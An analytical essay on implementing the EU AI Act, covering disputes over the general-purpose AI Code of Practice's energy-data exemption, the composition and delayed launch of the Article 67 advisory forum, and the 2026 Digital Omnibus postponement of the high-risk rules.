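On 16 July 2025, Benifei and McNamara called the Code a "compromise that retains core protections", MLex reported. They added, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), that the drafters had worked under lobbying and geopolitical pressure but had still balanced industry's concerns against civil society's demands on transparency, risk monitoring and fundamental rights. They called on all providers to sign and on the Commission to resist any dilution.

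Only a week earlier, both men had signed written questions about last-minute removals from the text. Timing may be part of the explanation, because the five MEPs wrote before the Code was published, and the published version kept a measure on public transparency. The political effect of criticism had also changed. Before 10 July, it might still have altered the text, but afterwards it would mostly have given companies a reason not to sign. Benifei told IAPP that providers had won concessions and so had no excuse, which fits this second explanation.

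Neither explanation removes the tension entirely. IAPP also reported on a letter that Voss posted on LinkedIn, in which the five maintained that the Code narrowed the Act's scope and created legal uncertainty. They could believe this and still prefer the Code to having none, but the co-chairs did not say so explicitly. Their endorsement shows that they accepted the result, but it does not show that they had abandoned their reading of Article 3(65).

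### Energy data

Lagodinsky, who had not signed the co-chairs' statement, continued to object. At the end of July, he criticised an exemption for energy data as a loophole and asked the Commission to fix it when it assessed the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission and the AI Board then confirmed the Code as adequate, according to the European Commission. In October, Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman. He argued that the exemption violates the Act's binding text and makes the duty unenforceable, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*.

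The complaint contrasts one line of the Code with Article 53 of the Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers energy consumption. If the consumption is unknown, a provider can base the figure on the computing resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Code's documentation form asks for the same data but exempts a provider that lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider", according to the Green Software Foundation, a non-profit.

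Lagodinsky has the stronger argument. The Act already allows an estimate when data is missing, while the Code excuses some providers from giving any figure at all. The difficulty of measuring energy use, which the Commission can cite in reply, is a reason to accept rough estimates, as the Act does. Irina Orssich, one of the Commission's AI officials, told an event in 2024 that during the negotiations it had been "hardly possible to measure" AI's energy use, Euronews reported. The Commission has since consulted on a way to measure it, according to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*. The dispute also matters less in practice than the word "disclosure" implies, because this documentation goes to regulators on request and not to the public.

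The Commission's reply to Lagodinsky, that it could only judge the Code as a whole, is harder to defend. The Commission probably cannot rewrite a text by independent experts, but that does not mean it has to ignore individual provisions. Under Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board are to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and they can hardly do that without comparing each provision with the corresponding duty. They could also have called the Code adequate except on energy, or asked the chairs for a correction first.

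The Commission also had stronger powers. It could have set common rules itself if it had found the Code unsatisfactory, as Eunews noted before the Code was finished. The March letter had asked Virkkunen to reject any code that did not reflect the Act's principles. The Commission accepted the Code and may still approve it through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" across the EU. Lagodinsky suggested this so that the Code would apply uniformly. Approving the text unchanged would entrench the exemption he objects to. But an implementing act has to stay within the law it implements, so the Commission would need to defend the exemption as compatible with Article 53, and the March letter's argument about lawmakers' powers would be stronger than it is against a voluntary code.

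The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry (case 3162/2025/MIK) on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). She asked the Commission to answer the concerns about energy data, to clarify why it thinks it cannot assess individual elements of the Code, and to explain what reasoning it would use in deciding on an implementing act. She also requested a first meeting by 20 March. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* listed the inquiry as still under way that spring, and no outcome is publicly known. The Ombudswoman can find maladministration and recommend a remedy, but she cannot order the Commission to change the Code or withdraw its approval.

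## Who sits on the advisory forum, and who was heard on the 2026 changes to the Act

The Code's drafters finished in July 2025, but Article 67 of the AI Act also sets up a permanent advisory forum in which companies and civil society advise the regulator together. Article 67 gives civil society a firmer position than Article 56 does for codes of practice, because it requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests.

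According to the European Commission's *Article 67*, a web page with the article's text, the forum provides technical expertise and advice to the Commission and the AI Board. The Commission appoints the members for two years. It must balance commercial against non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) against other companies, but the article sets no quotas. Five bodies have permanent seats: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

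The forum can only advise. It may write opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board requests them, and neither has to follow the advice. The Commission must consult the forum only on technical standards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the Commission must consult it, among others, when preparing a request for new standards or drafting "common specifications", the technical rules the Commission can write itself if standards are missing.

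### What Parliament had asked for

The Commission's original proposal had no advisory forum and only let the AI Board invite outside experts and talk to interested third parties. Parliament added a forum in its negotiating position of June 2023. Its amendments, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, already contain both balance tests in nearly the same words as the final Act. Other parts changed in the trilogue, the negotiation between Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

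| | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Groups named as members | Industry, start-ups, SMEs, civil society, social partners, academia | The same, without the social partners |
| Who appoints members | The AI Office's management board | The Commission |
| Meetings per year | At least four | At least two |
| Opinions | No request needed | At the request of the Commission or the AI Board |
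| Permanent members | Three standards bodies, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre without a vote | Three standards bodies, FRA and ENISA |

The change in who appoints the forum's members probably matters most. Parliament wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body, run by a management board on which only national authorities could vote and whose members could not have commercial interests in anything related to the Act. In the final Act the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission appoints the forum's members, largely decides what to ask them and receives their advice.

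"Social partners" is the EU term for trade unions and employers' organisations. Parliament named them as a group the forum should include, though it did not reserve a number of seats for them. In the final Act they appear only in the preamble. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 150* lists "civil society, including the social partners" among the groups that should take part. A recital helps to interpret the law but creates no duty of its own, so a union can cite it when asking for a seat but cannot insist on one. Oddly, the wording also puts employers' federations under civil society although they speak for business, which could make it harder to count commercial and non-commercial members separately.

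Parliament did better on fundamental rights. Its text gave the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights a non-voting place on the management board but no seat on the advisory forum, whereas the final Act makes the agency a permanent member of the forum.

### Ten months without a forum

The Act's governance rules, including Article 67, applied from 2 August 2025. The Code had already been published by then, so the forum could not have advised on it even if the Commission had set the forum up on time.

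In July 2024, more than 30 civil society organisations published recommendations on how the advisory forum should work. A similar coalition complained in the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), dated 9 July, that the AI Office had not addressed these recommendations. The Commission opened its call for forum members on 17 July, with a deadline of 14 September, according to MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum to guide implementation* (2025).

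Seven months after the deadline, the applicants still had no result. On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals, most of them academics, wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, in a letter published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026). They said they had asked the AI Office several times about the timetable but had not received enough information. They argued that, without the forum, discussions on banned practices, high-risk systems and fundamental rights took place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board. To contribute, groups needed contacts and experience in Brussels, which those working with the people most affected by AI often lack. They added that organisations with uncertain funding need to know dates in advance so that they can keep staff available.

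The Commission named the members on 1 June. Its press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), says it also sought a balance of gender and geography and a mix of expertise, which may explain some of the delay. The forum held its first meeting online on 19 June (FRA, 2026).

The public pressure came from civil society, and MEPs played little visible part. There is no known public letter or written question in which they asked for particular seats on the forum or complained about the delay, though the working group may have raised the matter with the AI Office in private. MEPs' early doubts about civil society's role in the implementation and their July 2024 letter about the Code did not concern the forum's membership. However, Parliament's negotiators had earlier secured the balance rule that civil society groups could now invoke.

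### Does the membership pass the two tests?

The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications. The forum also has five permanent members. The Commission's page about the forum gives no breakdown by category and refers readers to its register of expert groups for the names.

ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) gives a partial count, in which 36 of the 174 members (21%) represent organisations registered as non-profit. ECNL concluded that only a fifth of the seats go to groups focused on rights and the public interest. It has a stake in the matter, as its own Karolina Iwanska is a member of the forum.

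The figure does not prove that the Commission broke the rule on commercial and non-commercial interests. University researchers are usually non-commercial too, and ECNL did not count them. If all 36 non-profits are on the non-commercial side, that side would need 51 of the remaining 138 seats (37%) to make up half the forum. Academics and public bodies could conceivably hold that many. But a trade association funded by companies can also register as a non-profit, so 36 could overstate civil society's share.

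Article 67 names five groups for the forum (industry, start-ups, SMEs, civil society and academia) and requires an overall balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. This probably means that civil society and academia together should have about as much weight as business, and ECNL's count doesn't show whether they do. The Commission could also defend the non-profits' share by dividing the seats equally among the five groups, which would give each about 35, almost exactly what the non-profits got. But three of the five groups are commercial, so equal shares would give business 60% of the forum, which is hard to reconcile with the required balance.

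There is even less information on the balance between small and large companies. ECNL did not count them separately, and the Commission says on its page only that the members include SMEs and start-ups. Even a full list would need careful sorting by company size, because one trade association may represent both a software firm with ten employees and the large company whose model the firm uses.

A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A member from an industry federation may speak for hundreds of firms, and small charities are as short of staff for the forum as they were for the drafting of the Code. Because the forum has 174 members, subgroups will probably do much of the detailed work, and their composition could differ from that of the whole forum. ECNL itself said that a lot would depend on the voting rules and on who sat in the working groups.

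Members adopted the rules of procedure at their second meeting, on 16 November 2026, and elected one commercial and one non-commercial co-chair. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a signatory of the April letter. The commercial co-chair, Catarina Nunes Santos, is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese data analytics company. Non-commercial members therefore hold half of the leadership regardless of their share of the seats, and the commercial co-chair does not come from a large US model developer.

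The AI Office still largely controls the agenda. At the November meeting it presented possible subjects for advice, and members discussed AI companions or AI agents in small groups. The forum met twice in 2026, which is the minimum the Act requires and half the number of meetings Parliament had wanted.

### Who was heard on the Digital Omnibus

The forum started work too late for the first major revision of the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the revision on 19 November 2025, and the Council announced its formal adoption on 29 June 2026, ten days after the forum first met. An earlier start would have given the forum a chance to comment, but the Commission could still have chosen not to ask for its views. The Commission did use the June meeting to seek first reactions to its draft guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk, according to the Advertising Information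 Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026).

The Omnibus was mainly meant to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes the Commission's plan. The rules would start to apply some months after standards or other compliance tools became available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system. Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understood AI, or to register a system in the EU database if they had themselves concluded that it was not high-risk after all. The Commission estimated that the changes could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, about half of it from the change on staff training.

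Civil society groups objected to how the Commission had prepared the proposal. *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, said that discussion of the Omnibus had been limited to "reality checks" (meetings on how the rules work in practice) with "a small group of mostly industry representatives". EDRi gave no attendance figures.

The complaint goes too far in one respect, because the Commission also held an open call for evidence from 16 September to 14 October 2025. Non-governmental organisations and citizens used it to oppose a change to the timetable, while several business representatives asked for one. But Niestadt described the consultations as "quite brief", and some of them were specifically for smaller companies. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, on the grounds that its amendments were "technical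 in nature". This is a weak argument for a proposal that postpones a central part of the law by more than a year, and Parliament had urged the Commission only two months earlier to prepare impact assessments for all its legislative proposals. The argument also does not address EDRi's point about who attended the reality checks.

### The MEPs who backed delay

Parliament appointed Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, as IMCO's rapporteur for the Omnibus, alongside McNamara for LIBE. McNamara was therefore amending the law whose implementation he also monitored. This was not improper, and he knew well what was going wrong from the monthly hearings. But the dual role made him a less obvious choice to hold the Commission to the original timetable.

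In 2025, when the Code was late and the Commission was considering a pause in the duties on general-purpose models, McNamara called a delay "acceptable" but worried that a long one would deprive the law of momentum (Duball, *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*). On his appointment as rapporteur, he said that urgency "cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability". The first draft of Parliament's report nevertheless made only minor amendments and put "no real brake" on the Commission's ambitions, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act*.

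The two committees adopted their position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* attributes the delay mainly to the possibility that key standards might not be ready by August. Kokalari argued that companies needed clarity on whether their systems were high-risk, and that Europe should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". McNamara emphasised that the text was a compromise acceptable to most of Parliament and included a ban on "nudifier" apps, which generate intimate images of real people without their consent.

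The missing standards are the best argument for delay, particularly for small firms, which can rarely afford to work out compliance on their own. The civil society letter of July 2025 countered that industry representatives were mainly responsible for the slow work on standards, so a postponement would reward those who had caused it. Even if that is true of the large companies in the standards committees, it doesn't justify penalising small firms that never took part.

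Industry got much of what it wanted from the committees, though not everything. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, had asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the MEPs adopted both. This is limited evidence of lobbying influence, because they were already the latest dates the Commission's proposal allowed, and the Council had chosen them five days before the committees voted. The committees also wanted lighter duties for products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. Several business organisations had called for something similar the week before.

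On other points, the committees moved closer to the critics' position. They restored a simplified form of the registration duty, as civil society groups and the EU's data protection authorities had requested. They also allowed companies to process sensitive personal data to correct bias only when strictly necessary. CCIA Europe had sought a year for existing systems to start marking AI-generated content, but the committees cut the Commission's proposed six months to three.

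The final law kept the dates of December 2027 and August 2028 and banned systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. None of the main changes that Niestadt lists in the Commission's proposal concerns the advisory forum or the Code of Practice, although such a summary could omit a small amendment. One of them does affect companies that signed the Code. The Commission proposed that the AI Office supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company provides both the system and the model. The AI Office would then regulate many of the products of a company such as OpenAI or Google, as well as its models.
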